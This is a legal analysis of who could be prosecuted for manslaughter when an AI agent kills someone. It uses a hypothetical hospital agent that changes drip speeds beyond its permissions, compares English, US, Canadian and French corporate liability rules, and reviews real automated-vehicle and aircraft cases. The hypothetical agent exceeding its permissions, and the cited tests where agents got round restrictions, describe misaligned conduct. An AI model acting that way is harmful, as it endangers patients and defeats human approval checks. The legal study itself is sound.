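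This argument against the manager depends on somebody having done the tests. The *Rose* rule ignores what a proper check would have revealed, so a director who had never ordered any trials would have known nothing about altered drips, and his ignorance would, perversely, help to protect him. Running very few trials might protect him almost as well. If an agent exceeds its permissions 3% of the time, a developer who stops after 20 trials has a 54% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Giannini and Kwik quote the legal scholar Rebecca Williams's warning to the House of Lords about machine learning, that the law creates "a great incentive for human agents to avoid finding out" what a system is doing.

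Published research weakens the defence of ignorance. Large developers now publish the results of tests in which AI agents have got round their restrictions, and a competent director would know about them. A company that builds a similar agent can't easily call the same misbehaviour unforeseeable, even if it has never tested its own. Xiao's conviction is a useful parallel because the prosecution relied on what he knew to show that the risk of death was obvious when Carr-Gomm fell ill again. He had no medical training, but a six-year-old diabetic boy had died after one of his workshops in Australia, and Carr-Gomm had already become extremely unwell when she stopped taking insulin at another in Bulgaria.

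This general knowledge will not always be enough, however. Like any optometrist, Honey Rose presumably knew that a swollen optic nerve can be a sign of something grave, but this did not make the danger to Vincent Barker obvious. A prosecutor would have to show that the warning was much stronger in the hospital case. Fatal conditions are very rare among children who come for a routine eye test, but if comparable agents exceed their permissions in several trials out of every hundred, a developer that gives such an agent control of drips has been warned before it runs any tests. A developer whose agent books train tickets may have read the same research without any reason to expect a death.

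### Did anyone cause the death?

An act that no human chose came between each human decision and the death. According to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*, the Law Commission notes that defendants in civil claims might call an unpredicted output an intervening cause, which breaks the causal chain between their conduct and the harm. For example, someone who persuades a friend to walk in a forest is not responsible if a tree falls on the friend.

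In 2016, Gless and colleagues rejected this comparison for the time being because releasing a robot still created an exceptional risk. They thought robots might one day become so familiar that the public would accept some malfunctions as part of ordinary life, although makers would still be liable for preventable errors. AI is far more common now, but hardly any patient would regard a drip that changes its own speed as an everyday hazard.

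They add that what looks like a machine's whim may result from careless programming, and that the public may turn against robots if nobody is liable for the harm they do. Worry about public opinion is a reason to want a culprit, but it does not help prove that a particular person caused a death. A better reason the agent's act should not excuse the manager is that the approval step existed to prevent such acts.

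The precise event need not have been foreseeable either. In *A, Regina v*, a dangerous driving case from 2020, a truck driver fell asleep and hit the defendant's parked car, killing a passenger. The Court of Appeal held that jurors did not have to be sure this exact act was foreseeable. It was foreseeable that some vehicle might leave the carriageway and hit the car.

The director has a stronger argument because a person also intervened. The manager knew about the test results and deliberately removed the safeguard the director was relying on. English courts are much more willing to find that another adult's free and informed decision breaks the chain of causation than that a machine's malfunction does.

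Matthias doubted that anyone has enough control over a learning machine to be responsible for what it does. Bo, in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, argues that programmers of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons can have such control, because they decide how a system perceives its surroundings and reacts to them. Those choices still affect the system's behaviour while other people are using it. But Bo would hold programmers responsible only for risks their own job required them to prevent. If a car misreads a street sign because someone else labelled the training data wrongly, the programmer arguably could not have foreseen the accident. By this standard, the agent's permissions were the engineer's concern, and the decision to release it without a lock was the director's.

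Hospitals could try to restore control by making a nurse approve every action, as the developer intended. Giannini and Kwik doubt that this works well. People who passively monitor a machine become less attentive, and pilots who must suddenly take over from an autopilot are often disoriented. A nurse who has approved 300 harmless actions in a row may approve the next one without reading it. If that had happened here, the nurse would have been the nearest person to blame, despite having had little chance of preventing the death.

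The same doubt could help the manager. If the prosecution accuses her of failing to have a nurse check the drip, under *Broughton* the jury must be sure that the check would have saved the patient. Her barrister could call experts to say how often busy nurses approve things without looking. The prosecution might reply that any nurse would notice a drip set to twelve times its proper speed. It might also argue that the case concerns a positive act, giving the agent the power to act alone, rather than an omission. The verdict could depend on which description the court accepted.

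The difficulty is greater if the only accusation is that someone skipped a safety check. Suppose the developer skipped a standard check that had a 90% chance of catching the fault. A 90% chance of survival was not enough to convict Broughton, so this would presumably not be enough either, however disgraceful the decision to skip the check. No check is perfect, so developers could use this defence often.

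Other approaches would make causation easier for the prosecution to prove. A handout from the Oxford Law Faculty (2020) reproduces a jury direction from before *Broughton*, in which the judge said it could be enough if the defendant had deprived the victim of "a significant chance of survival". Bo describes theories in German criminal law under which the test is whether the defendant created or increased an unlawful risk, and skipping the check clearly did that.

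Prosecutors have one advantage with software. If the developer has kept the agent, experts can run the missing check on it as many times as they like, whereas nobody can repeat a patient's last hours. They may find that the check would almost certainly have exposed the fault. If the agent fails 3% of the time, for instance, 200 trials would have a 99.8% chance of revealing at least one failure. Even so, the jury would have to be sure that the developer would have acted on the result. A company with a history of ignoring its test results could argue that another test would not have prevented the death.

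The problem of many hands could arise here too, since the pump's manufacturer might have allowed outside software to set any speed and a pharmacist might have typed a misleading note. Giannini and Kwik point out that each contributor could say nobody would expect such a small lapse to kill someone months later. Krook adds that an outsider can make an agent depart from its instructions by giving it false ones.

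Opacity is a more serious problem here than it was for foreseeability. If experts can't tell whether the agent changed the speed because of its training, a false reading or the pharmacist's note, each contributor can blame the others. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts use a diagram of how the people, organisations and AI systems influenced one another to trace and divide the blame. The diagram could make the evidence easier to follow, but it would not allow prosecutors to combine several people's minor faults into one gross breach.

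### Was anyone's negligence gross?

Even if the prosecution proved everything else against the director, it would probably fail to show that his negligence was truly exceptionally bad. He postponed a precaution he should have taken, but he told customers about the failures and thought a nurse would catch them. A jury might well convict if he had concealed the two altered drips, or had kept selling the agent after learning that hospitals were switching off approval.

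The case against the manager is the strongest of the three. She had read about the fault, and she overrode a working safety system to save time, which is the kind of conduct the CPS tells prosecutors to look for. The jury might still see a bad decision between two dangers if the approval step was delaying urgent medicines, but it would probably be less forgiving if she only wanted to manage with fewer nurses.

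The person most likely to be convicted would therefore be someone who could make the agent safer in only one hospital, while the director could have protected patients in every hospital that bought it. The director's company may also have had more influence than he did over the decision to postpone the lock.

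## How can a company, and not only a person, be guilty?

Corporate attribution is the legal term for the rules that determine whose acts and state of mind count as a company's own. In the hospital case, these rules determine whether the developer is responsible for its product director's decision to postpone the lock, and whether the hospital is responsible for its operations manager's decision to switch off nurse approval.

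### The directing mind rule

For most of the twentieth century, an English company was guilty of a serious crime only if its "directing mind and will", in practice someone at or near board level, had committed it. In the leading case, *Tesco v Nattrass*, a supermarket advertised cheap washing powder when it had only full-price packs on the shelf. According to Red Lion Chambers' *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2026), the House of Lords held that the store manager's actions did not count as Tesco's because he was not part of its directing mind.

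The most notorious case under this rule arose from the loss of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. On 6 March 1987 it left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge, and managers on shore had dismissed requests for a warning light. A public inquiry found a "disease of sloppiness" at every level of the company.

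Prosecutors charged the operator, by then called P&O European Ferries, with manslaughter. The judge accepted that a company could commit the offence. The CPS's *Corporate Manslaughter* explains, however, that a senior individual who embodied the company had to be personally guilty of gross negligence. The judge would not let the prosecution combine several managers' faults. He found too little evidence against any one of them, and in 1990 directed the jury to acquit the company.

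Ten years later, the Court of Appeal confirmed the rule that a company could not be guilty of manslaughter unless an identified person was guilty too. Seven people had died after a train passed a red signal at Southall in west London with its automatic warning system out of action. The judgment, on the free online law library BAILII, records that the train company had paid a £1.5 million fine under health and safety law for "a serious fault of senior management", but the only employee on trial had been the driver.

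Small companies had no such protection. In 1994 a jury convicted OLL Ltd, which ran an activity centre, after four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. The managing director ran the business himself and was personally guilty, so the company was guilty as well.

The Law Commission has criticised the rule for rewarding companies with complicated structures and uninvolved boards, Red Lion Chambers reports. In a 2018 fraud case, a court held that even Barclays' chief executive and finance director were not the bank's directing mind for the deal in question, because the board had not given them full authority over it. *Corporate Manslaughter by Industrial Robots at Work* (Solaiman, 2016) predicted that the rule would in practice prevent successful manslaughter prosecutions of Australian employers whose robots killed workers.

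### The 2007 Act

The UK Parliament replaced the directing mind rule for deaths with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. An organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected of the organisation.

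Prosecutors can now combine the failings of several people, which they could not do in the ferry case. But a substantial part of the breach must lie in the way senior management ran the organisation. Senior management means people who play significant roles in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in actually running them. The CPS adds that senior management's failings need not be gross on their own, as long as the organisation's failings taken together are gross.

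The hospital's operations manager may not be senior enough, especially if she ran one department of a large trust. Prosecutors would then need evidence about the people above her, such as executives letting one manager remove a safeguard without a second opinion. At the developer, the product director probably qualifies if the scheduling agent is one of its main products. Jurors could consider his decision alongside the company's failure to check how hospitals were using the agent. The developer would reply that it had relied on nurse approval and warned its customers. Under the government's explanatory notes to the 2007 Act, an organisation is not liable if it had reasonable safeguards and a death happened anyway.

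The Act may also close the loophole that the *Rose* ruling created for people who never look for danger. In the CPS's view, prosecutors of an organisation do not have to prove a serious and obvious risk of death, because an inanimate body cannot foresee anything. If so, a developer that skipped its safety tests could be guilty even if ignorance of the danger protected its director. The prosecution would still have to prove that the failure caused the death, and would face the same difficulties as in *Broughton*.

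### Does supplying an AI system create a relevant duty?

The offence covers only the duties of care listed in the Act, including those connected with supplying goods or services, carrying on any other commercial activity, and using or keeping "any plant, vehicle or other thing". Examples in the explanatory notes include a retailer's responsibility for safe products and the NHS's treatment of patients.

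Lawyers have long argued about whether software counts as "goods", but the answer should rarely matter here. A company that sells access to an AI agent is supplying either goods or a service, and is acting commercially in any case. The Act also covers goods and services supplied free of charge, so giving the agent away would not take the company outside the list. A hospital that runs the agent is providing treatment and using a "thing".

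A duty on the list must also exist under the ordinary law of negligence, and this is the harder requirement to meet when the defendant is a developer several contracts away from the victim. The judge decides whether there was a duty, whereas in a case against an individual the jury decides whether the facts establish one. Public bodies also have exemptions. If the hospital used an agent to decide the order in which it treated emergency patients, the offence would generally not cover a fatal mistake in the order, but it could cover one in the treatment itself.

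### What the jury weighs and what the court can order

When deciding whether a breach was gross, jurors must consider any failure to comply with health and safety legislation, how serious it was and how much risk of death it posed. They may also consider attitudes and accepted practices within the organisation that encouraged the failure. The CPS also mentions earlier near misses, cost-cutting and breaches of the organisation's own written procedures as useful evidence. At an AI developer, the evidence could include messages in which managers treated failed safety tests as an obstacle to launching on time.

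The punishment is a fine, which the CPS says should normally be between £180,000 and £20 million, depending partly on the organisation's size. The court can also make a remedial order, requiring the organisation to correct what went wrong, and a publicity order, requiring it to announce its conviction. With a remedial order, a court could make the developer install the missing lock by a certain date. This could be particularly useful for software, because one update might protect patients in every hospital that used the agent.

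Nobody can go to prison under the Act, because individuals cannot commit corporate manslaughter or be guilty of helping an organisation to commit it. Prosecutors must charge individuals separately, as they did after two workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed at Greenfeeds. Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026) reports that the company received a £2 million fine in 2022 and a senior manager received 13 years in prison for gross negligence manslaughter.

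### Section 250

Since 29 June 2026, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has given prosecutors another way to charge companies. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the organisation commits it too. The definition of a senior manager closely follows the one in the 2007 Act. A narrow exception covers some conduct that takes place entirely abroad.

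A company can be guilty of a crime it did not authorise. According to Travers Smith's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the act need only be of a type that the manager had authority to do, or that someone in that position would ordinarily do. If the hospital's operations manager had authority to configure its software, switching off nurse approval would probably qualify, however foolish it was.

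At a discussion Red Lion Chambers hosted in July, the lawyer Francis Bond summed up the breadth of section 250 as "the four no's": the crime need not be strictly related to the business, it need not benefit the company, the company has no defence of adequate procedures, and the section is not restricted to crimes of intent. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) points out that a company could in theory be guilty of a fraud in which a senior manager stole the company's money. The section matters for manslaughter because it also covers crimes of carelessness.

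Chambers and Partners (2026), a legal publisher, calls gross negligence manslaughter the "clearest illustration" of the change, and Travers Smith and Kingsley Napley also use it as an example. A prosecutor may now have much less to prove. Suppose the hospital had forbidden its staff to switch off approval, trained them well and audited their compliance. These precautions would be a strong defence under the 2007 Act, but under section 250 the hospital would still be guilty if the operations manager was guilty of manslaughter and senior enough.

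None of the three explains how this fits with section 20 of the 2007 Act, which abolished gross negligence manslaughter "in its application to corporations". The official note on section 20 says that future prosecutions will fall under the 2007 Act, and section 250 does not repeal section 20. A prosecutor could argue that section 250 applies to any offence a senior manager commits, and that a later Act prevails over an earlier one. The company could reply that courts are reluctant to let a general provision override a specific one without clear words. Until a court decides, it is uncertain whether an English company can be charged with any form of manslaughter other than corporate manslaughter. The problem does not arise in Scotland, because section 20 did not abolish culpable homicide.

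Even if the lawyers are right, section 250 helps only when one senior manager is guilty of the whole offence. Prosecutors would again have to prove a serious and obvious risk of death, and they could not combine several people's faults. The ferry prosecution might well have failed under section 250 too. The 2007 Act is better suited to a death that results from many small failures around an AI agent.

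Prosecutors may also be slow to use the new power. A narrower version had applied to economic crimes since December 2023, but Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) reported in July that nobody had yet brought a case under it.

### The United States and Canada

American federal courts attribute crimes to companies more readily, under a rule called respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"). A company is guilty if any employee, however junior, commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Slaughter and May note that section 250 has no equivalent to this last requirement. The American requirement is easy to meet for a crime of carelessness, since an employee who cuts corners to finish a job is usually trying to serve the employer.

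But most American homicide cases are tried in state courts, and some states have narrower rules. The *Model Penal Code* generally requires the board or a "high managerial agent" to have committed, authorised or recklessly tolerated the crime. Companies do get convicted, though. In 2020, the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire started by its equipment.

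The American responsible corporate officer doctrine works in the opposite direction and makes an executive answerable for the company's offence. The Supreme Court established it in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a case against the head of a company that had shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors had found rodents in a warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Its president, John Park, said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction because his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and he had not done so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

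Prosecutors did not have to show that Park intended the violation or took part in it, so the doctrine would greatly simplify a case against an AI company's chief executive. But it comes from food and drug law, where a first offence is usually minor, and it does not make an executive guilty of manslaughter. Park was fined $250. The same statute also covers medical devices, including some software, so an American version of the hospital case might fall within it.

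Canada's Parliament passed section 22.1 of the Criminal Code, which sets out when an organisation is guilty of a crime of negligence, after an explosion killed 26 coal miners at Westray in 1992. The prosecution must prove that one of the organisation's representatives committed the offence, or that several behaved in a way that would have been an offence if one person had done it all. Representatives include employees, contractors and agents in the legal sense. The prosecution must also prove that the senior officer responsible for that part of the business, or the senior officers collectively, departed markedly from the care that could have prevented the offence.

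*When AI Kills*, an opinion piece from the Canadian internet law clinic CIPPIC, gives the example of Metron Construction, which pleaded guilty to criminal negligence causing death after an overloaded work platform collapsed. The piece argues that a company could be guilty in the same way if it showed wanton or reckless disregard for life when designing or deploying an AI system. The court would treat the system as a tool and examine what the company's senior officers had done about it.

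| Rule | Whose fault must the prosecution prove? | Can it combine several people's faults? | Can a company with good safety procedures be guilty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English directing mind rule | One person at or near the top | No | Yes |
| UK 2007 Act | The organisation's, with a substantial contribution from senior management | Yes | Not if it had reasonable safeguards |
| UK section 250 | One senior manager's | No | Yes |
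| US respondeat superior | An employee's, if acting partly for the company's benefit | Sometimes; courts disagree | Yes |
| Canada, section 22.1 | One or more representatives' and the responsible senior officers' | Yes | Unlikely if senior officers took proper care |

### When software makes the decision

All these rules depend on something a human did or failed to do. An AI agent is not an employee or a manager, so the company does not automatically answer for its behaviour as it might for a person's.

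Suppose the hospital had told a second AI agent to reduce delays on the wards, and this agent had switched off nurse approval. Section 250 would apply only if a senior manager had been grossly negligent in giving the agent that power. Respondeat superior would apply only if an employee had committed a crime. Canadian prosecutors would need to base the offence on the conduct of the people who set up the agent. The 2007 Act would work best, because jurors could consider how the hospital had organised its work, including its decision to let software remove a safeguard. They would still have to find that senior managers had contributed substantially to the breach.

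Replacing managers with AI agents could therefore protect a company much as an uninformed board did under the directing mind rule. Some scholars would respond by treating the agent as an employee. Martin Petrin, a professor of corporate law, would prefer to make the company's liability depend less on individuals.

In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, Petrin (2026) proposes that a company should be directly liable when the enterprise as a whole fails to meet an objective standard of care, even if no individual did wrong. He rejects legal personality for AI, partly because he shares the Law Commission's worry that it could become a liability shield. He also opposes strict liability for all AI because the risks vary so much between uses.

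Petrin expects real gaps in liability to be rare, because most harm can be traced to the way a company designed, tested, deployed or supervised its system. His evidence comes mainly from civil cases, such as one in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot. He identifies two possible gaps: harm that nobody could foresee despite reasonable care, and offences that require knowledge or intent that nobody had. A careful company would meet his standard of care, so that standard would not fill the first gap, and manslaughter should not fill it either.

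For deaths in the UK, the 2007 Act already does much of what he recommends. Parliament could go further by removing the senior management requirement, but a company might then be guilty of manslaughter because of failings among junior staff alone, which seems too harsh. If junior engineers can give an AI agent dangerous powers without anyone checking, the lack of supervision is usually senior management's failure anyway.

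*Corporate Accountability for AI* (Petrin, 2026) also describes three duties that directors and senior managers owe their own company: using AI sensibly in their own decisions, putting safeguards in place before the company deploys it, and monitoring it afterwards. A board should treat successful lawsuits over similar systems as a warning. A director who ignores such warnings may face a claim by the company or its shareholders, although the threshold for liability is high. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors are generally liable for poor oversight only if they utterly failed to set up controls or consciously failed to monitor them. Courts there have become more willing to hear claims about risks central to the business.

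These are civil duties, and breaking them is not manslaughter. But board papers showing that directors had read about a dangerous fault and done nothing would help a prosecutor too. In the long run, Petrin expects managers' personal fault to matter much less than the systems they put in place. If criminal law went the same way, companies would be easier to convict after a fatal failure, but fewer of the people who ran them would risk prison.

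## Who has been prosecuted when automated machines killed people?

Most of the deaths that have led to criminal charges involved cars or aircraft whose automation was much simpler than the hospital's AI agent. Prosecutors have usually charged the person at the controls. The main exceptions are French. In the most important one, an appeal court convicted an aircraft manufacturer and an airline in May 2026.

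### Ford's acquittal over the Pinto

An early prosecution of a manufacturer involved a car with no automation. In August 1978, a van ran into the back of a Ford Pinto in northern Indiana. The Pinto caught fire, and three teenagers died. Critics had warned that the Pinto's fuel tank could burst in a rear-end collision, and Ford had announced a recall that June. A grand jury charged the company with three counts of reckless homicide.

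The Indiana law used to prosecute Ford was too new to cover the design of a 1973 car, so the local prosecutor, Michael Cosentino, had to prove that Ford had recklessly failed to warn owners or repair their cars in the 41 days between the law taking effect and the crash. The judge also excluded many of Ford's internal documents because they concerned earlier models. Ford argued that the van had been doing about 50 mph and would have burst the tanks of other small cars too. The company faced a maximum fine of $30,000, but the jury acquitted it in March 1980.

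Such a short period would help a software developer less than it helped Ford, which had to write to owners and wait for them to visit a garage. The developer of an AI agent can often withdraw a dangerous permission from every customer within hours.

### Drivers who relied on the software

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Prosecutors said Vasquez had been watching a television show on her phone, which she denied. Tempe's police concluded that she could have stopped in time if she had been watching the road.

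The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, published its findings in November 2019. Uber's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also made the software wait a second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

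In March 2019, eight months before the Board reported, a county attorney announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but did not explain why. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Bo considers the case typical of a tendency to hold the users of self-driving cars responsible rather than the programmers.

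The case against Vasquez was simple to present because a video from inside the car showed her repeatedly looking down. A case against Uber would have needed experts to explain the braking delay and the changing classifications, and a jury to decide who had approved them and how dangerous they had seemed at the time. But Uber had decided to have one person watch an automated car for hours without a colleague, which people are bad at, so prosecutors could have treated her inattention as evidence against the company as well.

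Drivers of ordinary cars with driver assistance have been even less able to shift the blame. On 29 December 2019 a Tesla Model S left a motorway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people. The driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, was using Autopilot, a Tesla system that steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to stay alert. Prosecutors charged him, but not Tesla, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. At a preliminary hearing, a Tesla engineer testified that sensors had detected a hand on the wheel, but that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. Riad pleaded no contest, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt, and a judge gave him two years' probation in 2023.

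Other countries have treated drivers in much the same way. In 2020 a court in Yokohama, Japan, convicted a man who had dozed off while using Autopilot and killed someone on a motorway. In February 2026 China's Supreme People's Court published, as guidance for lower courts, the case of a drunk man who turned on driver assistance and went to sleep in the passenger seat. Nobody died, but he was found guilty of dangerous driving because a person who switches on such a system remains the driver. That rule is sensible for systems that need supervision, but it would be much less reasonable for a car whose maker had promised that the passenger could sleep. Some countries have separate laws for such cars.

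### A civil jury blames Tesla

The manufacturer has been easier to pursue in the civil courts. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. With his foot on the accelerator, the car went through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with Angulo and the victims' families, who then sued Tesla. They argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

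In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible and McGee two-thirds. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside, so Tesla would have to take its objections to a federal appeals court.

Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Its statute defines gross negligence as conduct "so reckless or wanting in care" that it amounts to conscious disregard of, or indifference to, other people's lives, safety or rights. The claimant must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the usual civil one and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The jury's finding about the maker of an automated system therefore resembles the one a manslaughter jury would have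 to make, but it required less certainty.

The division of blame would not have protected Tesla in a criminal court, because criminal juries do not divide responsibility into percentages, and a third of the blame is well above the minimal contribution that English law requires. Tesla's better argument would have been that McGee knew he was supposed to watch the road and chose not to.

### Companies charged with misleading regulators

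American prosecutors who charge the company behind an automated machine have often accused it of deceiving a regulator. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the aviation regulator, which had not received full information about the software. Prosecutors never charged the company with manslaughter. The department also charged one of Boeing's technical pilots, Mark Forkner, with fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2022. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the case against Boeing at the department's request, after the company agreed to pay further compensation and improve its safety procedures.

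In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. It then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over, but she survived. With no safety driver in the taxi to blame, federal prosecutors charged Cruise over a report to the regulator that left out the dragging. The company admitted that the report was false and agreed to pay $500,000.

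Charges like these don't require prosecutors to prove that a design decision caused a death or was grossly negligent, which are the hardest parts of a manslaughter case. But they can't be used against a company that was dangerously careless and told the regulator the truth about it.

### What happened on Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. An airliner measures its speed with pitot tubes, external probes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. About four hours into the flight, ice crystals blocked all three tubes, and the aircraft's computers could no longer determine its speed.

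The autopilot and the system that controlled the engines' thrust disconnected. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and in turbulence. Their display showed no message that the speed readings disagreed. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up too far, and in less than a minute the aircraft was stalling, with the air meeting the wings at too steep an angle for them to produce enough lift. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports a final fall of 38,000 feet in three minutes.

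The false speed readings lasted about a minute at most. The crew could have kept the aircraft steady until the readings recovered, but the co-pilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude or handling unreliable speed readings there. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither of them mentioned it. The warning's design may have added to the confusion. The computers rejected the readings that triggered it when the measured speed was below 60 knots, so it could fall silent while the aircraft was still stalled.

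The icing was a known problem. Newsday (2026) cites an Associated Press investigation that found Airbus had known of faults with this type of tube since at least 2002. The European regulator had examined the incidents and decided not to make airlines replace the tubes. Airbus and Air France had agreed to replace them anyway, and the first aircraft received new tubes on 30 May, two days before the crash.

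### From acquittal to conviction

French investigating judges dropped the case in 2019. The victims' families and pilots' unions appealed, and in 2021 a higher court sent both companies to trial for involuntary manslaughter. After nine weeks of evidence, the prosecutors said there was not enough to convict.

The trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023, although it found that both had been careless. Airbus had failed to replace the tubes after earlier incidents, and had not combined airlines' reports to see how widespread the problem was. Its cockpit display also gave pilots less detail about the fault than the aircraft automatically sent to engineers on the ground. Air France had not done enough to remind its pilots of the earlier incidents. But the judge, Sylvie Daunis, said "a probable causal link isn't sufficient", according to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France,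 Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023). Both companies remained liable for compensation.

The prosecutors appealed, and the Paris Court of Appeal heard the evidence again in late 2025. This time the prosecutors asked for convictions. Insurance Journal's *Air France, Airbus Dispute Pilot Roles in Rio-Paris Crash* (2025) reports that one defendant, Airbus, pointed to the pilots' mistakes, while the other, Air France, agreed with the prosecutors that the pilots were not to blame.

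On 21 May 2026 the court convicted both companies and fined each €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). It did not accept a merely probable link between the companies' faults and the deaths. Its list of those faults, *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), describes each one as having contributed indirectly "but certainly" to the situation that made the deaths possible.

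It found four faults by Airbus:

- After the first incidents in which all three tubes failed, Airbus did not add a message to the display that would have explained the fault within seconds.
- It had not introduced a procedure for recovering from this kind of stall, although experts said that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet.
- It continued to classify the loss of speed readings as "major" when it should have classified it as "hazardous". The higher rating would have allowed the regulator to order changes to training and procedures, and the aircraft to be grounded.
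- It was slow to tell airlines what it knew about the icing, which delayed better training.

Air France was at fault for not training its crews for this emergency and for not learning from a series of similar incidents that its pilots reported in 2008 and 2009. Its representative told the court that the airline could have provided high-altitude training but "sincerely believed it was unnecessary" (Marchand, 2026, *Air France, Airbus guilty of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*), although sincerity is not a defence to a charge of negligence.

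### What changed in the reasoning on causation

Both courts criticised the display and the failure to share information, but they viewed the pilots' role differently. The 2023 court thought better information might have improved the crew's chances but could not be sure it would have saved them. The appeal court, which convicted in 2026, attributed the crew's confusion to what the companies had failed to tell and teach them. It therefore rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' mistakes had broken the causal chain.

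The appeal court is persuasive on that point. Airbus and Air France were responsible for preparing crews for a known fault, and a badly prepared crew is likely to handle it badly. The same reasoning would apply if the developer of the hospital's software blamed a nurse for approving a dangerous drip when the software had never shown her that the drip's speed had changed.

The finding of certainty is harder to defend. The court says that a clear message or a recovery procedure would have allowed the crew to react properly, but these pilots had a loud and correct warning for 54 seconds and did not act on it. The experts' evidence about 35,000 feet shows that a crew could still have saved the aircraft, not that this crew would have done so with better training. Under the rule that freed Ceon Broughton, an English jury would have to be sure that this crew would have, and several jurors might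 well have doubts.

The wording of French law may account for part of the difference. *Code pénal article 121-3* (2017) refers to people who "contributed to creating the situation" that allowed the harm to happen. A court can more easily be certain that poor training helped to put an unprepared crew in the cockpit than that good training would have saved 228 lives. If French courts continue to ask whether a company helped create the situation, a company that skipped a safety check would benefit less from arguing that the check might not have worked.

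The appeal court held that Airbus's own "major" rating had influenced the regulator's decision to let the aircraft keep flying after it had looked at the icing. Such a decision would normally be good evidence that Airbus had behaved reasonably. AI developers also grade the seriousness of their systems' failures before reporting them, so a developer that played down a dangerous fault might get little protection from a regulator's failure to act on it.

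Neither conviction is final, as both companies announced appeals to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court. Airbus says in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the ruling contradicts the 2019 decision to drop the case, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' earlier position. According to the aviation magazine Airways, the Court of Cassation will decide whether the appeal court applied the law correctly, without reconsidering the facts. It can uphold the convictions, annul them or order another trial. The families' lawyer, Alain Jakubowicz, said in Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) that he thought a third full trial was possible.

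### Is it always the nearest human?

A second French conviction followed on 28 September 2026, when a Paris court found the Spanish airline Swiftair guilty of involuntary manslaughter over an Air Algérie flight that crashed in Mali in 2014, killing 116 people. Ice had again blocked sensors, this time on the engines. The automatic controls let the aircraft slow down until it stalled, and the crew did not react correctly. allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026) reports that the court found Swiftair's poor crew training had "certainly" contributed to the accident. The fine was again €225,000.

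| Case | Person at the controls | Company behind the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, Arizona, 2018 | Charged with negligent homicide; pleaded guilty to endangerment | Prosecutor found no basis for a charge |
| Tesla on Autopilot, California, 2019 | Convicted of vehicular manslaughter | No charge |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Died | Charged with deceiving the regulator; case dismissed |
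| Air France 447, 2009 | Died | Airbus and Air France convicted of involuntary manslaughter; both announced further appeals |
| Air Algérie 5017, 2014 | Died | Swiftair convicted of involuntary manslaughter |

In the two American car cases the driver survived, and prosecutors won a conviction against the driver and did not charge the company. In all the aircraft cases the pilots were dead and could not be charged. The French convictions are weaker evidence against the pattern than they first appear, because a prosecutor might well have charged the co-pilots of flight 447 too if they had survived.

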